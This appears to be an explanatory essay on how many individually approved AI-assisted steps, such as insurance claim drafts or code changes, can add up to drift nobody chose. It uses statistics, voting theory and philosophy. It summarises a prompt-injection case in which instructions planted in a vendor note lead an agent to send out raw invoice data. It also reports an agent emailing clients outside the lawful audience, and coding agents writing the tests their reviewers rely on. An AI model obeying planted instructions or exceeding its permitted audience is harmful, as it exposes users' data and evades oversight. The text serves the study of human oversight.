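# How many individually approved AI-assisted actions can add up to an outcome nobody reviewed

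## What it means to approve every step and not see the whole

In many organisations, an AI system now proposes actions and a person approves each one before it takes effect. For example, a programmer accepts or rejects a code change that a model wrote, or a caseworker signs a letter that a model drafted. This arrangement, often called "human in the loop", means that a named person has approved every action, but it does not ensure that anyone can tell where the actions together are leading the organisation.

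An insurer with 200 claims clerks might use an AI system to read each incoming claim, say for water damage in a house, and draft a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse, along with a letter giving the reasons. A clerk reads the file and approves, edits or rejects the draft. Each clerk handles 20 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 24 minutes for each, enough to read it properly. Together they approve 4,000 decisions a day. An auditor who checked any one of them would find it sound, with the right clause of the policy and a defensible amount. Yet after a year the insurer could be paying noticeably less for the same sort of damage than it used to. No manager would have chosen this, and each clerk would have seen only half a per cent of each day's decisions.

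A *step* is one small action that an AI system proposes and a person approves, edits or rejects. Here, each step is a claim decision. *Step-level legibility* means that the reviewer of a single step can understand what it does and why, as the clerks can. *System-level direction* is how an organisation, a codebase or a body of decisions changes as many steps accumulate. In this example, nobody at the insurer is watching it. *Drift* is a sustained change in a system that no one decided on as a whole. If the board had voted to pay less, the same fall in payments would be policy, not drift. A mild winter with few burst pipes would also lower total payments, but that would not be drift either, because the insurer would still treat any given claim the same way.

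Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, use "value drift" for a softer version of the same thing. For example, a manager avoids a hard conversation by having a generative AI tool draft performance feedback. The tone becomes smoother, and it becomes harder to tell who judged what. The habit breaks no rules, and it spreads because it feels helpful. This is an opinion article with no measurements, so it is mainly useful for describing what drift might look like from inside an office.

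Much of the evidence comes from software teams, which have a well-developed form of step-by-step approval called *code review*. Someone reviews a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes, before it enters the codebase, which is all of a project's code. Google's 2020 book on software engineering describes the process. The author uploads the change with a description, and a tool shows how the new code differs from the old. A colleague comments, the author revises, and once satisfied, the colleague marks the change "looks good to me", after which the author can add it to the codebase. With that mark, the reviewer vouches that the code is understandable and does what its author claims, which is almost exactly step-level legibility. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, who considers whether the change belongs there and how much work it will take to maintain,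 though one person often gives both approvals.

### Four ways the whole can escape its reviewers

Suppose the insurer's AI system drafts offers two per cent lower than an unaided clerk would make, so it suggests £2,940 for a ceiling and a carpet where the clerk might have written £3,000. Two experienced assessors could easily differ by more than that over the same ceiling, so the clerk has no reason to object and, judging by that file alone, is right not to. When clerks set the sums themselves, some were a little generous and others a little mean, and some of these differences cancelled out. Now one model drafts all the offers, and a tilt they share does not cancel out over 4,000 files a day. A small tilt in the same direction across many suggestions is called a *shared bias*.

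Something similar may already have happened in academic publishing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate by Russo Latona and colleagues that at least 15.8% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, had AI help. These reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same papers. Papers that received one had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than matched papers, and the gap was 4.9 points for borderline papers. A conference chair reading one mildly generous review would see nothing odd in it. The researchers had to infer which reviews involved AI, and the figures show an association, so something else about those reviewers may explain part of it.

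Other properties do not exist in any single step. For example, two neighbours claim for damage from the same burst pipe. One clerk approves a draft that pays for new flooring, and another approves a draft that deducts for the age of the old floor. The policy wording allows either. The unequal treatment is visible only when the two files are compared, so a clerk could not find it by studying either file alone.

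*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, this time with an attacker. A user asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools) to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The recipient is on the approved list, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who connects the attachment with an earlier step and with the user's original restriction can tell that the request breaks that restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, as distinct from a *local* one, which is evident in the request itself.

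*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) offers indirect evidence of the same problem, from a simulation in which no person approved the agent's steps. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager had to email quarterly updates to clients while a manager pressed for more recipients. When its instructions left out who was eligible, it contacted people outside the lawful audience in thirteen of fifteen runs, in one case reaching 220 people when fourteen qualified. Every email was well formed, and Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, concludes that a compliance officer reading the emails one at a time would have found nothing to object to. That is true of the text, but a reviewer who could also see the recipient's consent record could have stopped any email to an ineligible person. Like the invoice case, this is partly a problem of reviewers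 seeing too little context, and a better approval screen might fix much of it. The case of the two neighbours is harder, because even full context on one claim doesn't include the other unless someone looks it up.

The standard that reviewers apply can also shift, because clerks learn what a normal decision looks like from recent ones. If this month's drafts apply the exclusion for "gradual damage" slightly more strictly than last month's, they will still look normal, and next month's clerks will take them as the norm. This is a *moving baseline*, in which people judge each step against the latest state instead of a fixed starting point. The effect would be stronger if the insurer also fed approved decisions back to the AI system as examples.

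Google's rule for its own reviewers, as Willison (2019) quotes it, also compares each change with the present state of the code. Reviewers should favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system being worked on", even if it is imperfect. If every change really did improve the code, a thousand of them could not leave it worse. But a long series of changes that are each only about as good as what was there before can leave the code much worse. Google's guide for reviewers, *What to look for in a code review*, addresses this risk by telling them to refuse changes that degrade the code, because "most systems become complex through many small changes that add up". It also notes that the review tool usually shows only a few lines around each edit, so a reviewer may see four harmless new lines without seeing that they sit in a 50-line block that now needs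 breaking up.

An AI system's permissions can grow in the same way. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an agent's authority can expand gradually, with each extension reasonable given the one before, while its operators become less able to see what it does. The paper concerns agents that act largely on their own, so its argument applies only by analogy when a person approves each extension.

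Last, reviewers may stop checking what they approve. A clerk who has approved two thousand good drafts may approve the next one without reading it. This decline in scrutiny as approvals accumulate is called *habituation*. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for it among people who review pull requests written by AI agents. Approval rates rose for 65% of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five percentage points over time; reviewers with smaller changes were not counted. Reviewers might have approved more because the agents had earned their trust, but an analysis of the effort that went into comments favoured habituation over that explanation.

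Better reviewers would fix nominal approval, but not the shared bias, the property that exists only in a combination, or the moving baseline. Each of these can occur even when every reviewer is careful and every approval is correct on the evidence the reviewer has. Telling the insurer's clerks to read more closely, for example, would not change the two per cent.

### The case for approving each step

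Step-by-step approval has good arguments behind it, most of them older than generative AI. Google's book on software engineering calls small changes probably the most important practice for keeping code review quick. Small changes are easier to understand, and when something breaks, they make it easier to find the cause. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide to "change lists", the company's name for pull requests, suggests about 100 lines as a reasonable size and lets reviewers reject a change solely for being too large. A harmful change can be undone with a reversal that takes seconds to create, though it also goes through review. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended government by small steps on related grounds in the 1950s.

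In its rules for small changes, Google also tells its engineers to make sure that the entire system still works after every change in a series. If the system works at the start and every approved change leaves it working, it works at the end, however many changes there were and even if nobody looked at them together. Such a property is called an *invariant*. Where an organisation can state what it cares about as an invariant, approving steps one at a time protects the whole. The insurer could do this with a rule that every refusal must cite a clause of the policy. It would be harder to do with "pay about what we used to pay", because no single file can satisfy or violate that.

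A person who approves each step can also refuse. Without the clerk, the insurer may well have nobody read the files, or have a manager approve them a thousand at a time, and either would be worse for a claimant whose draft contains a plain mistake. The clerk may do better with the AI system's help, too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant with people who check whether creditors have met the legal requirements for a default judgment, the ruling a court gives when the defendant never responds. With the assistant, reviewers' average accuracy per case rose by 6.0%, and the time spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter.

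Google's practice suggests that its engineers do not expect reviews of single changes to settle the direction of the whole. According to the book, small changes can be easier to digest one by one but "more difficult to comprehend within a larger scheme". New projects generally go through a separate design review, and a code review is the wrong place to reopen the design. When a program generates changes in bulk, Google asks reviewers to comment only on problems specific to their own code and to take doubts about the program itself to an oversight group. These programs were not language models, but the same division of labour suits the insurer well, with clerks checking files and somebody else responsible for questioning the system that drafts them. Approved steps can also be hard to reverse. Developers at Google start to depend on new code soon after it goes in, so undoing a change sometimes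 breaks their work. Similarly, a family that accepted a low offer in January has long since paid for the ceiling by December.

Both sides expect a careful reviewer to catch many bad steps. They disagree about whether good steps add up to a bad outcome often enough to matter, and whether someone would notice during ordinary work before the problem had gone far.

### What would count as evidence

A bad overall result doesn't by itself show that step approval is inadequate. If the insurer's payments have slipped, the clerks may simply have approved bad files, in which case the remedy is better review of each file. Evidence against relying on step approval requires both that people who re-read a sample of the approved steps with fresh eyes judge them sound, and that a measurement of the whole against a fixed starting point finds a sustained change nobody chose. The strongest evidence in its favour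 would be an organisation that relied on step approval alone for years, then measured the whole and found it where its managers thought it was. Such a measurement is an *aggregate check*, an examination of many steps together or of the state they have produced. A firm that never makes one cannot supply evidence for either view, and a year without apparent problems at the insurer is consistent with both.

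Evidence about single cases is easier to collect, but it is also easy to over-interpret. The 6.0% gain for the reviewers of default judgments measures how many answers they got right, not whether the remaining errors favour creditors or debtors. If those errors fall evenly between the two, a court that handles thousands of such cases has little to worry about beyond the errors themselves. If most of them favour creditors, the court has become biased towards creditors even though accuracy per case has improved.

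Formal arguments can show that sound steps may add up to an unsound whole, and under what assumptions, but not how often this happens. Old bureaucracies and long-lived software provide real cases that ran for years, but people rather than AI took those steps, and it is seldom possible to isolate one cause. Experiments can isolate a cause. Hossain and colleagues had volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. Those whose screen spelled out the combined consequence of the earlier steps approved far fewer violating requests than those who saw only a short description of the next action, though much of that improvement came from showing people more of the facts. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, which is too short for reviewers' baselines to shift or for boredom to build up as it might over months on the job. Field data cover months of actual review work, but they usually lack a comparison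 group, and sometimes, as with the conference reviews, it is uncertain who used AI.

Studies of agents that work with no reviewer are even weaker evidence on this question. They can show what a long run of plausible steps turns into when nobody intervenes, but not which of those steps a person would have stopped. In Voroshilov's simulation, a clerk with the consent records open might have stopped most of them.

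## Formal arguments about sequences of approved steps

Careful approval of every file can protect some properties of the insurer but not others, and a little arithmetic and logic show which.

### A small lean over many files

If the insurer's average claim is £3,000, the AI system's two per cent lean makes each draft about £60 too low. Claims range from a stained ceiling to a ruined kitchen, so this example assumes that their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary around the average, is also £3,000. If b is the lean and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, then b = £60, σ = £3,000 and b = 0.02σ.

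An average bias of b per file adds up to bN after N files. Random variation in the total grows more slowly, because large claims partly offset small ones. If the files are independent, the standard deviation of the total is σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation for one file. With b = £60 and σ = £3,000, one clerk's day of 20 files has a total bias of £1,200 and a standard deviation of about £13,400, so the clerk has no hope of noticing the bias. The two are equal at 2,500 files. After a year of 250 working days, the 200 clerks have approved a million files, and the bias has reached £60 million against a standard deviation of £3 million.

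How many files would an auditor need to detect it? Suppose she knows last year's average exactly and compares this year's files with it. A standard test raises the alarm when the new average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one in either direction (the standard error is the scatter of an average, σ/√N). If nothing has changed, that gives a false alarm one time in twenty. For an 80% chance of catching a real lean, the lean has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Measured in standard errors the lean is (b/σ)√N, so she needs

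N = 2.8² × (σ/b)² = 7.84(σ/b)².

With b = 0.02σ, that is 7.84 × 2,500, or 19,600 files.

One clerk handling 20 files a day would take 980 working days, or nearly four years, to see 19,600 files. The 200 clerks together see that many in about five days. So the company has the evidence within a week, but only if somebody pools the files, and even then one audit in five would miss the lean. If the auditor has to estimate last year's average from a sample, that sample adds noise too, and she needs 39,200 files from each year.

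The lean is hard to see mainly because claims differ so much from each other. She could detect it far more easily by having a second assessor price a sample of the same claims without seeing the drafts. Comparing the two prices for each claim removes the effect of claim size and leaves the ordinary disagreement between the draft and the assessor. If that disagreement has a standard deviation of £300, the lean is a fifth of it and 196 files are enough, which is about ten days' work for one person.

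### One model behind every draft

The calculation so far treats the files as independent, and files that share a cause are not. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the deviations of any two files, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they move together perfectly. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, becomes

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0, this is the Nσ² of the independent case. With ρ = 0.01, a correlation nobody would notice between two files, and N = 10,000, the bracket is about 101, so the standard deviation of the total is about ten times larger than it would be for independent files. Ten thousand files form about fifty million pairs, and the small covariances of those pairs add up to more than the variances of the individual files.

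Each deviation has a part specific to the file and a part common to all the files. With a correlation of 0.01, the common part accounts for one per cent of the variance, so its standard deviation is a tenth of σ, or £300 here. The specific parts largely cancel as files accumulate, but the common part does not. The AI system's lean is one such common part. Until someone measures it, the insurer doesn't know its size or direction, and ρ reflects how far the total could go either way.

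This also invalidates the auditor's five-day calculation. Weather is a common cause too, since a hard frost raises many claims in the same week. N files with pairwise correlation ρ carry only as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.01, her 19,600 files count as 99, and no number of files would count as more than 100. To compare average payments, she has to correct for the weather or collect files over many periods of different weather. The second assessor avoids most of this problem because the frost affects both prices for the same claim.

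Having another copy of the AI system check the first one's drafts might be cheaper, but there is reason to doubt that it would add much. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model trade against each other on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula above ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were worth hardly more. Mixing two model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten copies worth about 2.2.

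Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce the answers people prefer. In the largest version they tested of one developer's model family, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 after that stage. The evidence is indirect because these markets had no human reviewers. The questions also came from a test of popular misconceptions, which models may share because they learned from the same texts. A clerk who has the file will make different kinds of mistakes, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers.

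Switching to another vendor may also help less than expected. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three older models from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overstated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Some of that correlation is unavoidable. If two sensible forecasters both give a 30% chance to something that then happens, both miss by 70 points in the same direction, even though neither copied the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues similarly that AI models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others are hard, so whether they agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that other researchers found among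 human forecasters. The gap suggests that the models have more in common than the humans did, though the humans were answering different questions. The models' shared lean towards "yes" is harder to attribute to the questions alone.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' lean had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on a forecasting website both before and after the release of ChatGPT. After adjusting for forecasters' movement towards the true outcome, their remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough, but that looks too low. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the study's own figures imply about 1,300. The result is therefore compatible with either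 no influence on human forecasts or a small steady one.

Correlation makes a bad total more likely without making the average decision worse. However, the average decision can get worse when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

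Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still free. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the firms would make better hires on average if both relied on their own evaluators.

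The proof needs two conditions, and both are fairly natural:

- When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. This is why a fresh ranking helps the firm that chooses second. With a common list, it always has to take the second name.
- The firm that chooses second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

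If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own evaluator, which gives an independent ranking. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so adopting the algorithm gains it nothing. But its rival's adoption still leaves it worse off, because the rival now leaves worse candidates behind. The same is true for the rival, so both firms are worse off than if neither had adopted. With a slightly better algorithm, each firm has a definite reason to adopt, and both still end up worse off.

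A manager who reviewed either firm's hire would see a recommendation from the more accurate method and be right to approve it. The loss appears only when the two firms' hires are considered together. It disappears if the algorithm is good enough, and the theorem depends on firms competing for the same people, which the insurer's clerks do not do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves the question open for other models of algorithmic monoculture. A measure of overall welfare can also miss effects on some people. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Peng and Garg found in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants find a match while making outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals in particular.

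### The order in which changes arrive

Reviewers can also approve a series of changes that leads to a result they all dislike. Suppose three managers decide by majority vote on changes to the insurer's claims manual. The current manual is x. Manual w is x plus an extra form that none of them wants, and y and z are quite different manuals. The managers rank the four manuals as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
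|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | x | w | y | z |
| Manager 2 | y | z | x | w |
| Manager 3 | z | x | w | y |

An AI system proposes replacing x with z, and managers 2 and 3 approve. It then proposes replacing z with y, and managers 1 and 2 approve. Finally, it proposes replacing y with w, and managers 1 and 3 approve. Every approval is honest and well informed, but the insurer ends up with w, its old manual plus the unwanted form. All three managers would have voted for x over w, but they never voted on that pair.

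The example has the same result without voting. If each change needs only one approval, as in much code review, manager 3 could approve the move to z, manager 2 the move to y and manager 1 the move to w. The result is also the same whether or not anyone chose the order to produce it.

McKelvey (1976), *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, shows how far this can go. Each option is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, which for the insurer might be generosity and speed. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers options closer to it, and a majority decides between each new proposal and the current state. The theorem assumes that every point can be beaten by some other point in a majority vote, which is almost always true in such a space. With an odd number of voters, an unbeaten point exists only if every *median line* (a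 line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side) passes through it, and a slight change in one voter's favourite point is usually enough to break that pattern.

Under these conditions, a finite chain of proposals leads from any point to any other, and a majority favours each step. Someone who chooses the proposals can therefore get any outcome they like, as long as they know everyone's preferences and the voters vote sincerely on each pair. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the chain can even end at an option that everyone ranks below some alternative, such as w in the example.

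Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) argued in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that it is much easier to lead voters towards the centre of their preferences than away from it. They used the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line, which is small when the voters' favourite points are nearly balanced around a centre. If its radius is r, one vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre. To keep moving outwards at that pace, the proposals have to swing back and forth across the whole space, and voters would presumably notice.

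A rule that each proposal must be close to the current state slows the outward movement much more. In their numerical example, r is 1 and no proposal may differ from the current state by more than 6 units. A state 30 units from the centre can then move outwards by only about 0.2 in one vote, a tenth of what it could do without the rule. This is reassuring, since organisations usually want AI systems to propose small steps. But the rule limits how far each step goes and leaves the number of steps free. By the same geometry, getting from 2 units out to 30 takes at least 14 votes without the rule and at least 75 with it. A committee that meets monthly would need more than six years for 75 votes, and a team that approves thousands of small changes a day would get through them in minutes. (Feld and colleagues suspected, without proving it, that in two dimensions such a rule eventually stops outward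 movement altogether.)

They also describe a much easier safeguard. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally votes on the status quo last, so whatever survives the earlier votes has to beat the starting point directly. Under that procedure, the managers would compare w with x and reject w by three votes to none.

Requiring every reviewer to approve every change also blocks the result. Manager 1 would refuse to replace x with z, so the sequence would never start. More generally, N approved steps lead from a starting state s₀ to a final state s_N. A reviewer has *transitive* preferences if, whenever she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. If she approves each step because she prefers the new state to the previous one, transitivity means she prefers s₂ to s₀, then s₃ to s₀, and eventually s_N to s₀. If the same is true of every reviewer, they all prefer the final state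 to the starting state.

This is the best formal argument that step-by-step approval can guarantee something about the overall outcome, and it also covers a single reviewer who approves everything. It requires her to know what state each step leads to and to judge by the same preferences throughout. The insurer's clerks don't meet the first requirement, because a clerk who doesn't know about the two per cent doesn't know what she is moving the company towards. Unanimity is also impractical. If all 200 clerks had to approve all 4,000 files, they would do 800,000 readings a day, and any one of them could block a payment that a family needed.

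### Judging each change against the last

Ordinary tolerances violate transitivity, even though it sounds like the least demanding part of that argument. Suppose a software team accepts any change that makes its program no more than 1% slower than the previous version. After 300 changes that each slow it by the full 1%, the program takes 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20, times as long to run as it did at the start. Even if the changes slow it by an average of only 0.25%, it takes more than twice as long.

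The team has a good reason for its tolerance. If timings of the same program vary by 3% from run to run, detecting a 1% slowdown with the test described earlier takes about 140 runs of each version, which few teams would do for every change. The mistake is comparing each change only with the version before it. If the team instead required every change to leave the program no more than 10% slower than a fixed release, the tenth 1% slowdown would fail the check, even though the program would be only 1% slower than it was after the ninth.

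An AI system's output can shift the baseline that reviewers use to judge its later work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how AI companies use coding agents on their own software. The agent writes code, a person reviews it, the company adds it to the codebase, and the agent reads that codebase as context for its next task. Over months, the agent writes a growing share of the tests and documentation that reviewers rely on to tell normal from abnormal. If the agent has a systematic bias, the bias ends up in the material that is supposed to reveal it. Carlucci and colleagues inferred this from public documents and had no data on whether it happens, so it is only a plausible mechanism.

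*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents a simpler, philosophical version of the problem. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each passing slightly more electric current through the body than the last. The person cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agonising. Each week the self-torturer may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but can never permanently go back. Each move seems to bring $10,000 with no added pain. At setting 1,000, the self-torturer has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be free of the pain.

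The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that the self-torturer's preferences form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. If his preferences were transitive, preferring each step would mean preferring setting 1,000 to setting 0. Unlike the clerks, he also has all the relevant information, because once a week he may try every setting before deciding. He can feel what the highest settings are like, but comparing neighbouring settings still leads him to them.

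Quinn thought such preferences could be reasonable, and that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and stick to it. The difficulty is that when he reaches that point, he can still get another $10,000 for a change he cannot feel. White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) discusses this approach as a question about when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

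Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that neighbouring settings are equally painful. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe their argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one in words. For at least one pair of neighbouring settings, the frequencies of his descriptions must differ. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence of a small difference in pain, and at some point the extra money stops being worth the extra pain. This is the auditor's method applied to pain, and it has the same problem, since telling 3.7% from 4% with the usual test would take about 64,000 descriptions of each setting.

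Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and that the puzzle remains even without any hidden difference between steps. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each decision to smoke one more is identical to the last, so if the first was worth the risk, the ten-thousandth is too. They answer that a life without serious pain is a "vague project", with no definite moment at which it succeeds or fails, and that having such a project permits a person to refuse the next step even when that step, taken alone, is the better option.

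In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson treats the self-torturer's choices as a version of the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves none. Philosophers widely agree that "one grain never makes the difference" is false, even if nobody can say which grain does. Elson argues that "one more setting is always worth $10,000" is false in the same way. Some step is a mistake, but which one is unknowable or perhaps indeterminate.

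Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the self-torture case with pollution. Economists assume that a little pollution can be justified by its benefits, that a lot cannot, and that the optimum lies somewhere between. But he doubts that knowing an optimum exists would help someone wearing the device, who could reach it without recognising it. He also discusses Chrisoula Andreou's proposal that a rational person ranks broad categories of outcome, such as "fantastic" and "terrible", as well as individual settings. On this proposal, the person makes sure to stop at a setting in a good category, even though the next setting always looks slightly better.

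These philosophers disagree about whether each step was reasonable, which affects how an organisation should read its records. If Elson is right, at least one of the 300 approved slowdowns was a mistake. If Quinn is right, perhaps none was. Either way, someone who reviewed the 300 approvals one at a time would not find the cause of the slow program, and a limit on total slowdown, measured from a fixed starting point, would have prevented it. Budolfson's worry about recognising the optimum is less serious here, because the limit doesn't have to be ideal. A team that chose 10% when 15% would have been better has lost very little compared with a team whose program runs 20 times slower.

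### When checking each step is enough

Reviewing one step at a time is enough to protect some properties. Programmers prove things about software this way, using a method that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the late 1960s. A program may repeat a block of instructions millions of times, too many to check one by one. The programmer instead finds an invariant, like the one in Google's rule for small changes, and proves once that no repetition can break it.

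Double-entry bookkeeping works in the same way. The insurer records every movement of money as entries that add up to zero, so a payment of £2,940 to a claimant adds £2,940 to "claims paid" and subtracts £2,940 from "bank". An empty ledger adds up to zero, and approving a transaction whose entries add up to zero doesn't change the total. The ledger therefore still balances after a million such transactions, although no clerk has looked at more than one or needed to know the current total.

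The guarantee covers only the stated property. A ledger would still balance if the fair payment was £3,000 or if the money went to the wrong person. The guarantee fails if even one transaction can enter the ledger unchecked. Someone also has to choose which properties to state and keep them up to date. Carlucci and colleagues mention automated tests at AI companies that flag code edits violating security-related properties, but they found nothing in the public documents about who writes the policies those tests enforce.

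Invariants that depend on the current state need more care. Suppose the insurer's payment account must never fall below zero. The account holds £5,000, and two clerks approve payments of £3,000 at the same moment. Each clerk checks the balance and finds enough money, but together the payments overdraw the account. Similarly, two software changes can each work with the existing code but break when combined. Step review still prevents the overdraft if the system applies the payments one at a time and repeats the check just before each one takes effect. The 10% limit on a program's slowdown likewise becomes an invariant if every change has to pass a comparison with the fixed release.

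The property "a new employee can understand the system" can be lost through changes that are each easy to understand. Suppose each approved change adds a special case to the insurer's claims software, such as an exception for listed buildings or a different deadline for one region. A reviewer can understand each change in a few minutes. After 300 changes, a new programmer has 300 special cases to learn and, since any two might affect each other, 44,850 possible pairs to check. At some point a new employee can no longer understand the system. As with Elson's heap, nobody could identify the change that made the difference, so no reviewer ever had a reason to refuse one.

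The team could look for a substitute that works as an invariant, such as "the software contains no more than 50 special cases". A reviewer can enforce that by counting, and it would probably help, but it doesn't guarantee that newcomers can understand the system, because 50 tangled special cases may be harder to understand than 100 tidy ones. Finding out whether newcomers can understand the system requires testing it with one, which is impractical for every change.

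The same distinction between what a reviewer can check in one step and what she cannot applies to the other examples.

| Kind of property | Can step review secure it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that each step satisfies or breaks by itself (the ledger balances) | Yes, if no step bypasses review | The property holds at the start and every approved step preserves it |
| A limit on the current state (the account stays above zero) | Yes, if the check happens just before the step takes effect | Two steps that are each fine can break the limit together |
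| A limit on total change (no more than 10% slower) | Only if the reviewer measures from a fixed starting point | Tolerances measured from the latest version multiply |
| A result that all reviewers prefer to the starting point | Only if every reviewer approves every step, knows where it leads and has stable, transitive preferences | Different majorities, or different single approvers, can lead to an option that everyone likes less |
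| Absence of a small shared bias (offers two per cent low) | No | The lean is far smaller than the normal differences between files and shows only when someone pools or re-prices many of them |
| Equal treatment of similar cases (the two neighbours) | No, unless the reviewer looks up the other file | The property belongs to the pair of decisions |
| A vague quality of the whole (a new employee can understand the system) | No | No single step visibly breaks it |

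## Precedents in bureaucracies and safety reviews

Agencies and companies made large changes through series of small decisions long before they used AI. Their records cover years and help show whether anyone noticed these changes and whether those who noticed could do anything about them. The proofs don't cover either question.

### When the people who object cannot undo a change

Political scientists call it *bureaucratic drift* when an agency moves policy away from the bargain that legislators struck in passing a law. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987, 1989) analysed it as a principal-agent problem, in which elected politicians (the principal) delegate work to an agency (the agent) that may want something different and is hard to monitor.

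Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the government limits a pollutant. The House of Representatives wants 3, the President wants 7, and each prefers policies closer to their own ideal. They compromise on a statute that sets the policy at 4. The agency that carries out the statute wants 6, so it writes detailed rules that produce 6.

Only a new statute can undo this, and a new statute needs both the House and the President. (The example leaves out the Senate, the courts and the two-thirds vote that overrides a veto.) The House wants to move the policy back down, but the President would veto any point below 6 because it is further from the President's ideal of 7. The President would like to move up to 7, but the House would refuse. The policy therefore stays at 6, and the same reasoning applies to every point from 3 to 7. An agency whose own ideal was 9 would have to stop at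 7, because the House and the President would agree to replace an 8 with a 7.

The House ends up with a policy it might never have voted for. If the policy stood at 1 before the statute, the House would have accepted anything up to 5, which is as far from its ideal as 1 is, and would have rejected 6. The agency can reach 6 in one jump or in twenty moves of a tenth of a point each. Either way, the House complains and the policy stays. A policy's survival through years of congressional oversight therefore shows only that nobody able to overturn it did so, not that the people who agreed on it still want it.

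The insurer could get stuck in the same way even after somebody notices the low offers. Suppose the finance director and the head of customer service must both agree to a change in the claims guidance. If the finance director is content to pay two per cent less, the offers stay low, even though the two would never have agreed to introduce the cut.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought that punishing an agency afterwards is often too weak a control, and that legislators therefore set the agency's procedures in advance. If an agency has to announce its plans and invite comments, the people who stand to lose hear about a new policy before it is in place. Jonathan Macey, a legal scholar, doubted that the resulting delay helps much, since it also gives later interest groups and a later Congress time to push for something else.

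Requiring approval for each step is a stronger safeguard than this kind of oversight, because the side that wants a change has to get consent for it. An agency that needed the House's consent before every change could not get above 4. But that works because the House knows where 4 is and cares about the distance from it. The insurer's clerks compare each draft with ordinary practice, so they aren't defending any particular point on the scale.

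### Small choices that add up to a large loss

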